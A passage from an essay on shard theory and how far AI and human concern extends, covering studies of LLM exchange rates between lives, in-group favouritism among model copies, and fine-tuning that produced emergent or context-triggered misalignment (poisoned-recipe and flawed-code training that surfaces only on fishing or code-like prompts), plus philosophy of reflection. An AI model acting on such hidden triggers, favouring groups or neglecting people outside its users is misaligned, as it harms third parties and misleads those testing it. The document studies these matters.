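The formula can turn a slight preference into an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, so such a rate doesn't necessarily show a readiness to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. Suppose the two values of b differ by 0.46. One Japanese life then equals about 1.6 American lives if a is 1, but ten if a is 0.2. A model that barely responds to the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it hardly distinguishes between the countries.

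The results also depend on which answers the model can choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer in the middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

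Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that a model with no preference often chooses the first option every time, or the second every time, and that averaging over both orders correctly turns this into a tie. Their utility scales fit the choices much better after averaging. But averaging only detects ties that the model breaks by position. If the model breaks a tie by country, because one name fits the sentence slightly better, the result looks just like a preference.

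One critic reran the experiment with the released code but changed each option to state that one group would live and the other would die. The number of American lives that the model valued the same as one Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the number of Christian lives per atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The critic thought that the original wording let the model treat the options as news about events outside its control. The study's first author replied that they had intended this reading, and that the rates also moved much closer to one when the models reasoned before answering.

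None of this proves that GPT-4o weighs all lives equally. Its developers would want it to answer "No preference", and Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright. We shouldn't accept that denial if the model's choices contradict it. GPT-4o seems to favour some countries over others slightly but fairly consistently, though the size of the exchange rate is a poor measure of how strongly it does so.

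Newer models are no more stable. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a smaller version of the experiment on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

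Shard theorists might welcome this result, since they expect values to vary with context. Trhlik and colleagues instead suspect that because a model learns from school essays and Reddit posts by people with different values, it may take on some of those values along with the style. They also couldn't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted.

The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, used similar forced choices to compare lives by race, sex and immigration status. According to the version in Pirate Wires (2025), the models were current as of October 2025. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. Because the method is so similar, the same objections about wording and neutral answers apply. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies forced choices to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5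 and Claude Fable 5, but its questions about countries concern influence and trust, so it doesn't update the exchange rates between lives.

Unequal treatment isn't always partiality. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, a 2026 study, found that the compensation models propose for a one-hour delay differs between countries. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because wages and the actual costs of a delay differ too.

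### Favouritism between made-up groups

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, avoided nationality and religion by inventing groups, as Tajfel and colleagues did with schoolboys. She split eight copies of a model into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each copy divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and received a written record of who had given what to whom. Chen then tested each copy with single decisions, changing one thing at a time.

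She measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider. In one version of the task, the model lost nothing by giving points. In the other, it could keep any points it didn't give away. The table shows how much favouritism the group label produced by itself and how much the record of earlier rounds added.

| Model | Label alone, free to give | Label alone, costly to give | Added by record, costly to give |
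|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

gpt-4.1-mini strongly favoured anyone with the right label when giving was free, but once giving had a cost, the label mattered much less and the record mattered more. As with the prize money at the Delhi sports meet, testing only one level of cost would have been misleading.

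The record also affected how most models treated strangers. In the costly version, it raised gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism between two labelled newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between members the model had already played with. This resembles the behaviour of the rats that learned to free unfamiliar members of another strain, but the cause appears to be different. When Chen wrote the record herself and showed groups treating each other equally, favouritism fell to about zero. When it showed the model's own group favouring the other side, the model favoured the other side too. This happened with all fifteen OpenAI models she tested.

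Chen concludes that the models conform to what they see their group do. Nobody rewarded them for favouring anyone during the experiment, and they only read the record before deciding, so her results are closer to people picking up empathy by watching others than to a child earning smiles. Conformity may also explain gpt-6-astra's behaviour. It split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the groups that played real rounds, so its record contained no favouritism to copy. It responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented record of two hostile groups.

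The record stopped affecting gpt-4.1-mini when the instructions were rewritten in plain prose, but it affected the nine stronger models under every wording.

In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), an insider and an outsider recommend different wrong answers to a question. Since both answers are wrong, their quality can't justify consistently siding with the insider or the outsider. But this design measures whom a model believes, and a person can trust insiders more without caring more about their welfare.

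Models' attitudes to animals are harder to explain by rewards. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether models recognise and condemn speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. The models were good at recognising it but often treated it as acceptable, especially towards farmed animals. This attitude is easy to find in human writing, but it is hard to think of rewards that would have taught it to chatbots. The study suggests that the models reflect the values of the societies they learn from.

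### Training that spreads and training that stays put

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied in 2023 was early evidence that a network's goals can depend on the situation. Researchers also knew much about how it had acquired those goals. It was one of fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The networks differed in the size of the area in the top-right corner where the cheese could be, which ranged from a single square to fifteen squares by fifteen. Outsiders can't compare the reward histories of commercial language models in this way.

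Researchers studying language models have instead taken a finished model and trained it a little more. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on programming tasks in which the answers contained unrequested security flaws. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It shows that a disposition learned in a very narrow setting can spread far beyond it.

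In a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found ways to confine the bad behaviour to certain contexts. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 per cent were poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. Afterwards the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

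Mixing the flawed code with harmless conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were flawed code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked the model to format its answers like code, the figure was 25 per cent. Training the model on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the flawed code did not remove all the misalignment, and code-like questions could still bring it out.

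This fits the earlier account of contrast fairly well. When trained only on flawed code, the model had no examples showing that its new behaviour was limited to programming. The harmless recipes provided that contrast, and the poisonous tendency became tied to fish. Concern could become tied to a topic in the same way. A model trained to be considerate in medical conversations and indifferent elsewhere might seem caring to anyone who tested it only with medical questions.

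But these models learned by copying examples rather than by earning rewards, and they learned to do harm without favouring anyone. Dubiński and colleagues mention an earlier case closer to shard theory, in which another team's model remained misaligned only in certain contexts after reward-based training on human feedback.

### Copied weights or rewarded ones

If a language model weighs some beneficiaries above others, it may have copied that preference from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, even across companies, and they suspect that shared training text is the cause. Trhlik and colleagues also point to pre-training, because models from three countries all changed their preferences with the task. This evidence isn't decisive, because companies may also reward similar answers.

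Later training can change how much weight a model gives different beneficiaries. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They too used examples instead of rewards, so their result doesn't show that rewards in particular situations would produce the pattern shard theory describes.

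An experiment could separate the two explanations by rewarding a model for helping one group and then testing whether it also helps other groups. Researchers would start with several identical copies of a pre-trained model and invent three groups that nobody has written about, the Talvins, the Orreks and the Pellams. Each copy would read stories about people in need and choose between two fixed answers, to help or to walk away, and the rewards would differ between copies.

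| Rewards during training | What shard theory predicts |
|---|---|
| For helping Talvins and Orreks alike | Readily helps Pellams too |
| For helping Talvins, with a penalty for helping Orreks | Favours Talvins, and may neglect Pellams |
| For helping Talvins, the only people ever in need | May help everyone or only Talvins |
| Unrelated to helping | Treats the groups as it did before |

Copies in the first, second and last rows would read the same stories, so differences between them couldn't come from the text. The answers would have to be fixed, because copies that wrote their own would soon be learning from different words. The third copy would read the same stories with the Orreks' troubles removed, and would need its own comparison copy with unrelated rewards. If all the copies treated the three groups alike, reward would have little to do with their concern. Researchers would also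 have to swap the groups' names, offer a neutral answer, vary how much a copy must give up to help, and run the tests in several kinds of task.

None of the studies described here ran this experiment. Chen controlled what her models read about their groups but didn't train them. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on different examples, so the text changed as well.

Even if the result were clear, the human writing in the model's training data could partly explain it. Dubiński and colleagues mention the idea that narrow training can bring out a whole character, so that a model trained on flawed code starts to act like a villain. Likewise, a copy penalised for helping Orreks might neglect Pellams because it has started to act like the bigots described in its training text. Human writing would then have determined how far the change spread, even though the reward caused it. Repeating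 the experiment with a simple network never trained on human text, like the one in the maze, would remove this problem.

Testing distance bias would need a different comparison, because a language model encounters everyone as text. The user is the closest equivalent to someone who is present, and the user's approval often determines the reward. Under shard theory, we would expect a model trained on users' ratings to put the user's interests ahead of those of people the user mentions. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same conversations, rewarding one for looking after users and the other for looking after the people users mention.

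## How an agent's values act on one another when it reflects

Pope and Turner's 2022 post describes how experience might lead people to favour those near them. Pope and Turner leave out some parts of value formation, including moral philosophy, so they don't explain how someone who notices this tendency might decide to change. People do notice it, as when a man reads Singer's essay, realises that he would ruin his shoes to save the child in the pond but has never sent money abroad, and wonders whether he should care more about distant children.

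*Shard Theory*, a short online overview of the programme, suggests that negotiation among shards could explain why moral reflection changes people's values. It doesn't describe the negotiation, but we can build a rough account from remarks that Turner and others made elsewhere.

### Values about one's own values

Adults have world models that include themselves. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. If he imagines walking past the bag on his way out but doesn't foresee stopping to eat, he will wrongly predict what he does. Predictive learning corrects such mistakes, so he gradually learns what activates his shards and can then plan around them, for example by leaving through the back door.

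This allows shards to respond to the agent's own character. Suppose a father predicts that his temper will frighten his daughter. The shard concerned with her then bids for a plan that would weaken the temper, such as going to anger management. He doesn't need to have been rewarded for changing his character before, because the shard already favours plans that his world model predicts will be good for his daughter.

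An agent reflectively endorses a value if, when it considers having that value and what it leads to, the shards active at the time bid on balance to keep it. Endorsement can differ from how strong the value is in everyday life. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but want to lose the habit, or feel only a faint urge to help strangers and wish it were stronger.

### When reordering helps everyone

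In Turner's story about diamonds, the AI eventually has one subshard for seeing diamonds and another for acquiring them. A nearby diamond activates the first, so the AI goes to look at it and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 diamonds elsewhere. It could have acquired those first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. Once the AI can predict this, both subshards favour that order. Turner expects the AI to remove such conflicts by rewriting itself until its shards reach a values handshake, in which they settle on one consistent set of priorities.

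The same thing can happen with concern for people. Marta reads a request to translate a medical letter by midnight for a refugee she will never meet, from a country she knows nothing about. Later that day, her neighbour comes to her door and asks for help moving a wardrobe, today or tomorrow, whichever suits her. If Marta acts on whichever shard is most active, she moves the wardrobe at once and is then too tired to translate the letter. If she translates the letter tonight and moves the wardrobe tomorrow, the refugee gains a great deal at no loss to the neighbour.

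Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Marta only has to foresee that, unless she decides beforehand, she will say "now" when she opens the door. She doesn't have to care more about the refugee than she did before.

This kind of reordering should often benefit distant people. A neighbour asks in person, so their request tends to get priority by default even when it could have waited. But reordering doesn't help when both needs are urgent and Marta can meet only one.

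### Consistent and still partial

Now suppose the wardrobe has to go tonight because the van leaves in the morning, and Marta's settlement gives a benefit to her neighbour five times the weight of an equal benefit to the refugee. If moving the wardrobe is worth 2 units to the neighbour, it scores 10. If translating the letter is worth 8 units to the refugee, it scores 8, so she moves the wardrobe. She would translate the letter only if that were worth more than 10 units to the refugee.

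The settlement makes her more consistent. Before it, she might have weighted the two people equally while reading the request, but 20 to 1 in the neighbour's favour when the neighbour was standing in front of her. She could have promised the translation in the afternoon and broken the promise in the evening. With a fixed weight of 5 to 1, she makes only promises that she will still want to keep. But she now favours the neighbour even while reading the request, when she used to treat the two equally. Reflection can therefore turn a bias that depended on the situation into a general policy.

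The argument for reordering doesn't support equal weights. Moving to equal weights from a 5-to-1 ratio in the neighbour's favour isn't a Pareto improvement, because he would lose some of the conflicts he now wins, and the shard concerned with him would get nothing in return.

Marta could nevertheless look impartial to someone who saw only her bank statements. If a donation does 20 times as much good in the refugee's country as on her street, she will send the money abroad even with a 5 to 1 bias towards her neighbours. To detect the bias, an observer would have to see her choose when the money would do more good abroad, but less than five times as much.

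### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that explains why consistency alone doesn't settle the weights. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives it with little mathematics, and the derivation fits Marta's case.

The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that judgements of what is good for each person, and of what is good overall, follow expected utility theory. In this theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and the value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The second, ex-ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

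Let each person's scale run from 0 (no help) to 1 (all the help they could use). Let Marta's overall scale run from 0 (neither gets help) to 1 (both get full help). On Marta's scale, full help for the neighbour alone has value w, and full help for the refugee alone has value v.

Suppose Marta gives the neighbour partial help worth a on his scale. The scale is defined so that this is as good for him as full help with probability a. Nobody else is affected, so by ex-ante Pareto the two are equally good overall, and the partial help is worth a × w overall. Likewise, partial help worth s on the refugee's scale is worth s × v overall.

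To find x, the value of giving both people their partial help, compare two coin tosses. With the first coin, both people get their help on heads and neither does on tails. With the second, the neighbour gets his on heads and the refugee gets hers on tails. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of help in either case, so the two tosses are equally good for both of them, and therefore equally good overall. The first toss is worth 0.5x and the second is worth 0.5aw + 0.5sv, so

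x = aw + sv.

The result is a weighted sum, but the derivation doesn't determine how large w is compared with v, only that both are positive and add up to 1. Marta's weights of 5/6 and 1/6 satisfy every condition, as would equal weights or a ratio of 99 to 1. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) strengthen the connection between Harsanyi's theorem and utilitarianism, but admit they don't show that the weights are equal.

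Equal weights require another premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality. Under this principle, an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people swap their levels of well-being. Suppose the neighbour and the refugee are equally badly off, and full help would make either of them equally well off. Then helping only the neighbour and helping only the refugee differ just in who gets which level, so w and v must both be 1/2. Marta's settlement violates this principle but none of the conditions that make her consistent. She would adopt the principle only if one of her active shards already favoured it, or if something other than consistency moved her towards a simpler rule.

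The figure of 5 to 1 also assumes that we can compare benefits to different people on a common scale. If we can't, rescaling one person's benefits could make unequal weights look equal, and the ratio would mean nothing. Even with a common scale, giving equal gains unequal weight isn't always partiality. An agent that values each person's well-being by its square root counts a rise from 0 to 1 as much as a rise from 9 to 16. It gives priority to the worse off, whoever they are, like the medic who treats the worst wounded first.

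The theorem is about people, but its reasoning also applies to the shards in a handshake if each shard ranks gambles consistently and the settlement never rejects a plan that all of them favour. These conditions are demanding for something as simple as a shard, which Pope and Turner compare to a thermostat. The theorem therefore describes where reflection might lead an agent that became fully consistent, which most people never do.

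### Where the agent does its thinking

Only shards active during the handshake take part in it, so the circumstances in which an agent reflects could affect the weights. To illustrate this with the three cues from earlier, suppose the settlement weights each person in proportion to how strongly they activate the agent's concern at the time. The agent knows what both the neighbour and the refugee need, but only the neighbour is of a familiar kind.

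| Agent's history | Neighbour in the room | Neither in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Rewarded for helping many kinds | 2.2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Rewarded for helping own kind only | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Reflecting away from the neighbour halves each ratio, because the neighbour's presence supplied half of the activation. The remaining difference comes entirely from familiarity. In this illustration, someone who has helped many kinds of people in person could become nearly impartial just by thinking the matter over alone, while the girl from the divided town could do so for years and still favour her own community by 10 to 1.

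The weights and the rule of proportion are invented, and a vivid memory or a photograph could partly substitute for the neighbour's presence. Still, if Pope and Turner are right about why people favour those in front of them, solitary reflection should reduce distance bias more reliably than familiarity bias.

How people have learned to reflect may also matter. One reader of Turner's story suggested treating self-reflection as a context like any other, in which rewards strengthen some conclusions more than others. A student praised for impartial arguments in a philosophy seminar would then reach different conclusions from one whose family praises loyalty when they discuss such questions, and neither would necessarily be discovering what they had valued all along.

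Another reader thought the settled values would mostly extend the one or few shards most closely connected with reflective thought, such as a shard for doing science or one for gaining power. The agent would treat the rest as urges to plan around. He regards his own urge to eat ice cream this way, since he feels it whenever he sees some but doesn't think eating it is a fundamental moral good. If someone's sympathy were mostly an urge set off by faces, reflection might weaken their concern for the neighbour without replacing it with concern for the refugee.

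Turner also suspects that prohibitions have little influence on reflection. The juice shard grew because each success led the baby into new situations where reaching for juice brought more reward. A shard against killing can't grow this way, since it only stops things from happening. He guesses that it would stay primitive and that other shards would lead the agent to plans that get around it, so he would rather teach an AI to protect and help people. By the same reasoning, a child who has learned only that she mustn't be unfair to foreigners may have less to draw on when she reconsiders her values than a child who has often enjoyed helping them.

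### How a shard resists its own weakening

A mother hears about a meditation course that would lead her to love all children equally. Her world model predicts that afterwards she would spend fewer evenings reading to her son, so the shard concerned with him bids against the course. This shard favours plans that are good for her son, and she predicts that she would do less for him if she loved him less. The shard can therefore bid against the course without aiming at its own survival.

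If a mother's concern for other children grew to match her concern for her son, she would love him as much as ever, but she would sometimes put their needs first where she used to put his. If she foresaw this, the shard that makes her care about him would give her a reason to resist the change. It would give her no such reason if the other children's needs could wait or were easy for her to meet, so concern might widen most easily where it doesn't compete with existing attachments.

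Shards may also influence which plans a person seriously considers. Turner tells a story about Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man, Rick. Converting would please him, but she would reject the idea if she considered it directly. The shards concerned with Rick therefore favour smaller steps with respectable reasons, such as going to church once because it's polite. She enjoys the visits, develops a religion-shard and eventually converts. Turner calls this value drift, meaning that reward substantially changes the balance among the shards active in everyday situations.

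One reader objected that all shards use the same world model, so if it predicts that going to church will lead to conversion, the shards opposed to conversion should respond to that prediction too. Turner guessed that some planning happens below awareness, where not every shard can access it, but he said he was uncertain. Another reader thought that no hidden plan was needed. On his account, Alice thinks of many fragments of possible plans, drops any that one of her shards strongly opposes, and combines the rest.

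That simpler version is enough to explain how partial concern might survive reflection. The man on the train considers giving to a distant charity, but dislikes the thought of having less to spend on his children. Then it occurs to him that charities waste money. None of his shards strongly opposes this thought, so it stays with him and he never asks how much more weight he gives to his own children than to others. Drift could also widen his concern without any reflection. If he went abroad for an adventure, taught in a village school for a month and enjoyed the pupils' thanks, he might come home with an unplanned shard for children there.

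While the theory was still in draft, one of its developers described moral philosophy as a negotiation over whether to admit a new shard. In his example, someone's everyday values give little guidance about which charity to support, so the person considers classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total of everyone's happiness. It works well for that choice, but it also applies to matters that the older shards already handle. The person looks for cases where the principle clashes with those shards. Each time they find one, they change the principle, stop applying it to such cases or give it up.

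A principle of equal weight might be a good way for Marta to choose between two charities abroad, but it would also require her to spend the money for her son's piano lessons on other people's children. She could keep the principle by applying it only to the income she sets aside for charity. Many people seem to do this, and are strictly impartial with a small budget and partial with the rest. The negotiation between her values explains why this boundary might hold, but not why some people come to apply the principle to the rest of their income.

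### Soares and Turner on unpredictable reflection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, responded to Turner's diamond story in October 2022. One objection was that small differences in how an agent resolves its internal conflicts can lead to very different values. People care about others enough that they probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, yet they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care about people who are out of sight, or might instead decide that nobody deserves more concern than they would get in the abstract. Soares thinks the choice depends on the details of how they reflect.

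His other example is someone who really enjoys belittling another group but feels slightly uneasy about it. We can't infer from the strength of the enjoyment that it, rather than the unease, will survive reflection. Soares complained that Turner's account of reflection established little more than that the AI would learn it had shards. Only some of those shards would concern diamonds, and he saw no argument that reflection would end up favouring them.

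Turner replied that he had given an argument: an agent that makes its decisions mainly according to whether they lead to more diamonds will reject new values if adopting them would produce none. He agreed that reflection seems sensitive in some ways, and that the subject needs "a mathematical theory of value coalitions."

Turner also thought the example about the other group was less mysterious than Soares suggested. A shard can lose out by directly opposing what other powerful shards favour, as hostility to outsiders opposes kindness and empathy. Such a shard would also have to be active in many situations, including reflection, to survive. Two shards that merely need the same resources can instead divide them. An agent that valued both diamonds and staples might use one comet to make diamonds and another to make staples. Turner still called Soares's concern a live and legitimate worry.

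Turner's reply works best for hostility and for an agent with one dominant value. It is less helpful on how far concern extends. Favouring a neighbour doesn't directly oppose kindness to strangers, and the two mostly compete for time and money. On Turner's account we would therefore expect both values to survive and divide those resources, but he has no argument about how much each would get. His main argument even makes partiality look fairly stable, since a parent who decides mainly by what happens to her own children would reject values that neglected them.

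It also doesn't settle the bomb case. Before reflecting, the person cares a great deal about victims in view and little about victims out of sight, and resolving this difference either way preserves part of what moved them before. A commenter in *Value drift threat models* doubts that reflection reliably protects anything except an agent's most central goal, and thinks that even this goal might change after a lot of learning. For most people, the welfare of distant strangers is far from central, so on this view reflection would do little to protect it.

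Another reader asked Turner whether shards, which needn't be very intelligent, might mistakenly settle on priorities with bad results. Turner thought they would reject any priorities that they could foresee having strange and bad results. This protects the agent only from results it can foresee. Marta might accept 5 to 1 because it sounds reasonable for wardrobes and letters, without working out that it also means saving one neighbour rather than four refugees.

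### Reasoning in writing

When Pope and Turner published their post, few people could watch an artificial agent reflect. Developers have since trained language models to write out their reasoning before they answer (chain-of-thought). The person who asked the forum question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* pointed out that this text gives researchers a much better, though imperfect, view of how models reason, and said it might be time to re-evaluate the theory.

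Written reasoning may also affect which of a model's dispositions become active, because each sentence the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. For example, if a user asks for help getting a refund from a small shop, the model might write that the shopkeeper could suffer too. That sentence adds a person the user never mentioned, and it could activate any learned tendency to consider third parties. But a model trained to please its users might just as easily write about the user's frustration.

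The main reply in the discussion was that shard theory fits language models and people's usual behaviour fairly well, but fits animals better than adult humans. The respondent thought that the models don't maximise anything or aim at reward, but expected both to change by default as models became more intelligent and reflective. A model might become more coherent until it effectively maximised whichever goal, or collection of goals, had won the competition among its shards. Or it might form an accurate concept of reward and pursue reward, as people sometimes seem to when they go looking for excitement. The theory would be useful only until such a shift, and the respondent mentioned delaying the shift as one possible strategy.

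These two outcomes would affect the model's concern for others differently. A model that maximised a collection of goals could do so as coherently with weights of 5 to 1 as with equal weights, so greater coherence wouldn't make it impartial. A model that aimed at reward would help people only as a means to reward, and whom it favoured would depend on whose welfare affected its ratings. If only users gave ratings, it might neglect everyone else, however carefully it reasoned.

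The questioner had once made a similar criticism, that the most goal-directed shards would eventually take control and the theory would stop applying. But Chan lists this takeover among the theory's nine theses, so the questioner wondered whether shard theory was meant to cover only the period before the takeover. Nobody in the discussion settled this.

No one there compared a model's reasoning with its treatment of different beneficiaries, either. The study of exchange rates between lives offers a hint, since its first author said that the rates moved much closer to one when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning may have activated a more general concern for people, or it may have helped the models recognise a question to which their developers would want an even-handed answer. To tell these apart, researchers could hide the comparison inside an ordinary task, such as planning a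 relief budget, and check whether reasoning still brings the rates closer to one.

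## Whether care for particular people becomes care for everyone

Marta's settlement kept her concern for her neighbour separate from her concern for the refugee and fixed how much each counts. On reflection, she might instead decide that she really cares about people in general, and that the neighbour and the refugee are two examples. If minds tend to simplify their values like this, someone who starts with a few attachments could end up impartial, even though the bargaining among their shards didn't require it.

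### Old values as special cases

In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how an agent may come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Scientists trade off simplicity against fit with the data. Ngo thinks that with values, an agent trades off simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping the values and goals it already has.

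Ngo's clearest example of systematization is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. It gives answers where the intuitions gave none but contradicts many of them, so Ngo thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. One commenter thought it gave up too much to count as a successful systematization. Ngo's examples that fit better with conservatism include the widening of the moral circle from oneself and the people nearby to a far larger group.

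This process could stop well before care extends to everyone. Suppose a man has made 100 decisions about whom to help and could replace them with any of three rules. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Concepts in the rule | Earlier decisions it overturns |
|---|---|---|
| Help the 40 people on this list | 40 | 0 |
| Help members of my community | 2 | 5 |
| Help everyone equally | 1 | 30 |

Suppose he scores each rule by adding the number of decisions it overturns to λ times the number of concepts in it, where λ measures how much he cares about simplicity, and picks the rule with the lowest score. If λ is 0.1, the three rules score 4, 5.2 and 30.1, so he keeps his list. If λ is 1, they score 40, 7 and 31, so he switches to the community rule. He becomes impartial only if λ is above 25, meaning he would overturn more than 25 earlier decisions to remove one concept from his rule. A moderate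 preference for simplicity therefore widens his concern to his community but not to everyone.

Ngo adds that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts the agent already has, so the child who kept hearing about "our people" would find the community rule especially easy to adopt. The number of existing attachments should matter too, since someone who cares about only two people has little to simplify.

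Ngo criticizes proponents of shard theory for overlooking how much systematization could weaken some values. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful. Similarly, a father who came to value everyone's welfare might start to see his love for his daughter as just a good way to get one child looked after.

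He wrote the post mainly out of concern about AI. In one of his examples, an AI's values include human morality and coordination with other AIs, and it simplifies them to benevolence towards agents in general. People would then be only some of those it cared about. But he expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have less need to save space.

### Everyone's welfare as a means

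Thane Ruthenis, another AI alignment researcher, once held a similar view but gave it up. In the discussion of Ngo's post, Ruthenis asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would replace them with a fourth just because it summarises them. The agent could use the summary for quick decisions, but it would keep checking that it was still getting the three things it wanted. The summary could replace them only if the agent's desire for simplicity outweighed its other values. Ruthenis pointed out that having no values at all would be simplest, and doubted that people desire simplicity that strongly.

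He thinks something else explains why people's values seem to become more general. We model the world at several levels, from individuals through social groups and countries to civilisation as a whole. To plan at a higher level, an agent has to work out what its lower-level values imply there. On his proposal, the value of a high-level state is the expected value of the low-level states it stands for:

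U(h) = E[u(x) | h] = Σ P(x | h) × u(x).

Here h is the high-level state, x is a detailed state that h could stand for, u(x) is how much the agent values x, and P(x | h) is the probability of x given h. Ruthenis says this leaves out many complications.

Suppose Irene plans the budget for a town of 1,000 people and cares only about two of them, Alice and Bob. She assigns a value of 1 to each of them being well off and 0 to each not being well off. Every resident has an 80 per cent chance of being well off in a good year for the town and a 50 per cent chance in a bad year. A good year is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 to Irene, and a bad year 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. So she wants the town to prosper, even though the other 998 residents add nothing to either figure.

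This is how Ruthenis thinks "I like Bob and Alice" turns into "I like people". There are fewer things to value at higher levels, so different attachments often lead to the same general aim. An official who cared only about two other residents would want the town to prosper just as much as Irene does. Ruthenis imagines an agent that loves Alice and Bob and plans on a world scale. It might promote the whole human economy, but other people's welfare would remain "wholly subordinate" to its love for those two.

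To see how this differs from caring about everyone, suppose Irene can choose between two policies. Policy A gives every resident 1 unit of benefit. Policy B gives Alice and Bob 3 units each and takes 1 unit from each of the others.

| Total benefit to | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 2 | 6 |
| The other 998 residents | 998 | −998 |
| All 1,000 residents | 1,000 | −992 |

Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob prefers B, by 6 to 2, while someone who cares equally about everyone prefers A, by 1,000 to −992. Irene might still choose A if she relied on her rule of thumb that what is good for the town is good, but she would choose B if she checked that rule against her reasons for adopting it, as Ruthenis's ideal agent always would.

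An official who chose A after careful thought might still not be impartial. If she cares about everyone but gives Alice and Bob w times as much weight as anyone else, A is worth 2w + 998 to her and B is worth 6w − 998. She prefers B only if w is above 499, so she could give Alice and Bob 400 times as much weight as anyone else and still choose A.

Most decisions about the town wouldn't reveal the difference, because a new clinic or cleaner water would benefit Alice and Bob along with everyone else. The difference matters more if the agent is powerful enough to create options like B. It would also show if Alice and Bob moved away and Irene stopped caring whether the town prospered.

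### Vague values and new cases

Ngo replied that finding a more general concept can change the ones beneath it. Before Darwin, people had a messy idea, mixed up with theology, that organisms suited their environments. Darwin's theory showed that this idea had never quite made sense. Ngo thinks many values are like this. People may have no clear answer to what counts as lying, or to what they should do when two of their moral rules conflict. They can keep their old values and accept these gaps, or adopt a simpler value that fills the gaps but may change the old ones a lot. Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice when part of their thinking doesn't make sense and to correct it.

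Ruthenis answered that people whose rules conflict hesitate but then follow the rule that matters more to them, as if they had added up scores. Ngo thought this only moved the vagueness into the scores, since small differences in score would decide the hard cases.

They also disagreed about whether a better understanding of the world changes how we feel about our friends. Ngo gave the example of students with strong political beliefs, whose feelings about friends on the other side often change. Ruthenis conceded that people are messy, but maintained that if you understand your friend correctly and your love for her doesn't conflict with your other values, learning how her job affects society or how her brain works shouldn't change that love.

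Ngo's argument seems more convincing for loyalty to a group than for love of a particular person. It is usually clear who Alice is, but less clear who counts as a countryman. Someone loyal to her countrymen may have to decide whether they include an emigrant's daughter who has never visited, or a foreign nurse who has worked in the country for thirty years. She might decide by asking why countrymen matter to her. If she answers that they need help and she can give it, her concern should extend to foreigners in general. If she answers that they have built a life together, it should extend to the nurse but not to famine victims abroad. So the vagueness gives her a reason to look for a rule, but the rule she finds need not be impartial.

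She may not even need a rule, because she could make an exception for the nurse and leave the rest of her loyalty unchanged. One commenter suggested that people can settle conflicts between values this way, and compared moral skill to skill at chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions.

### When means turn into ends

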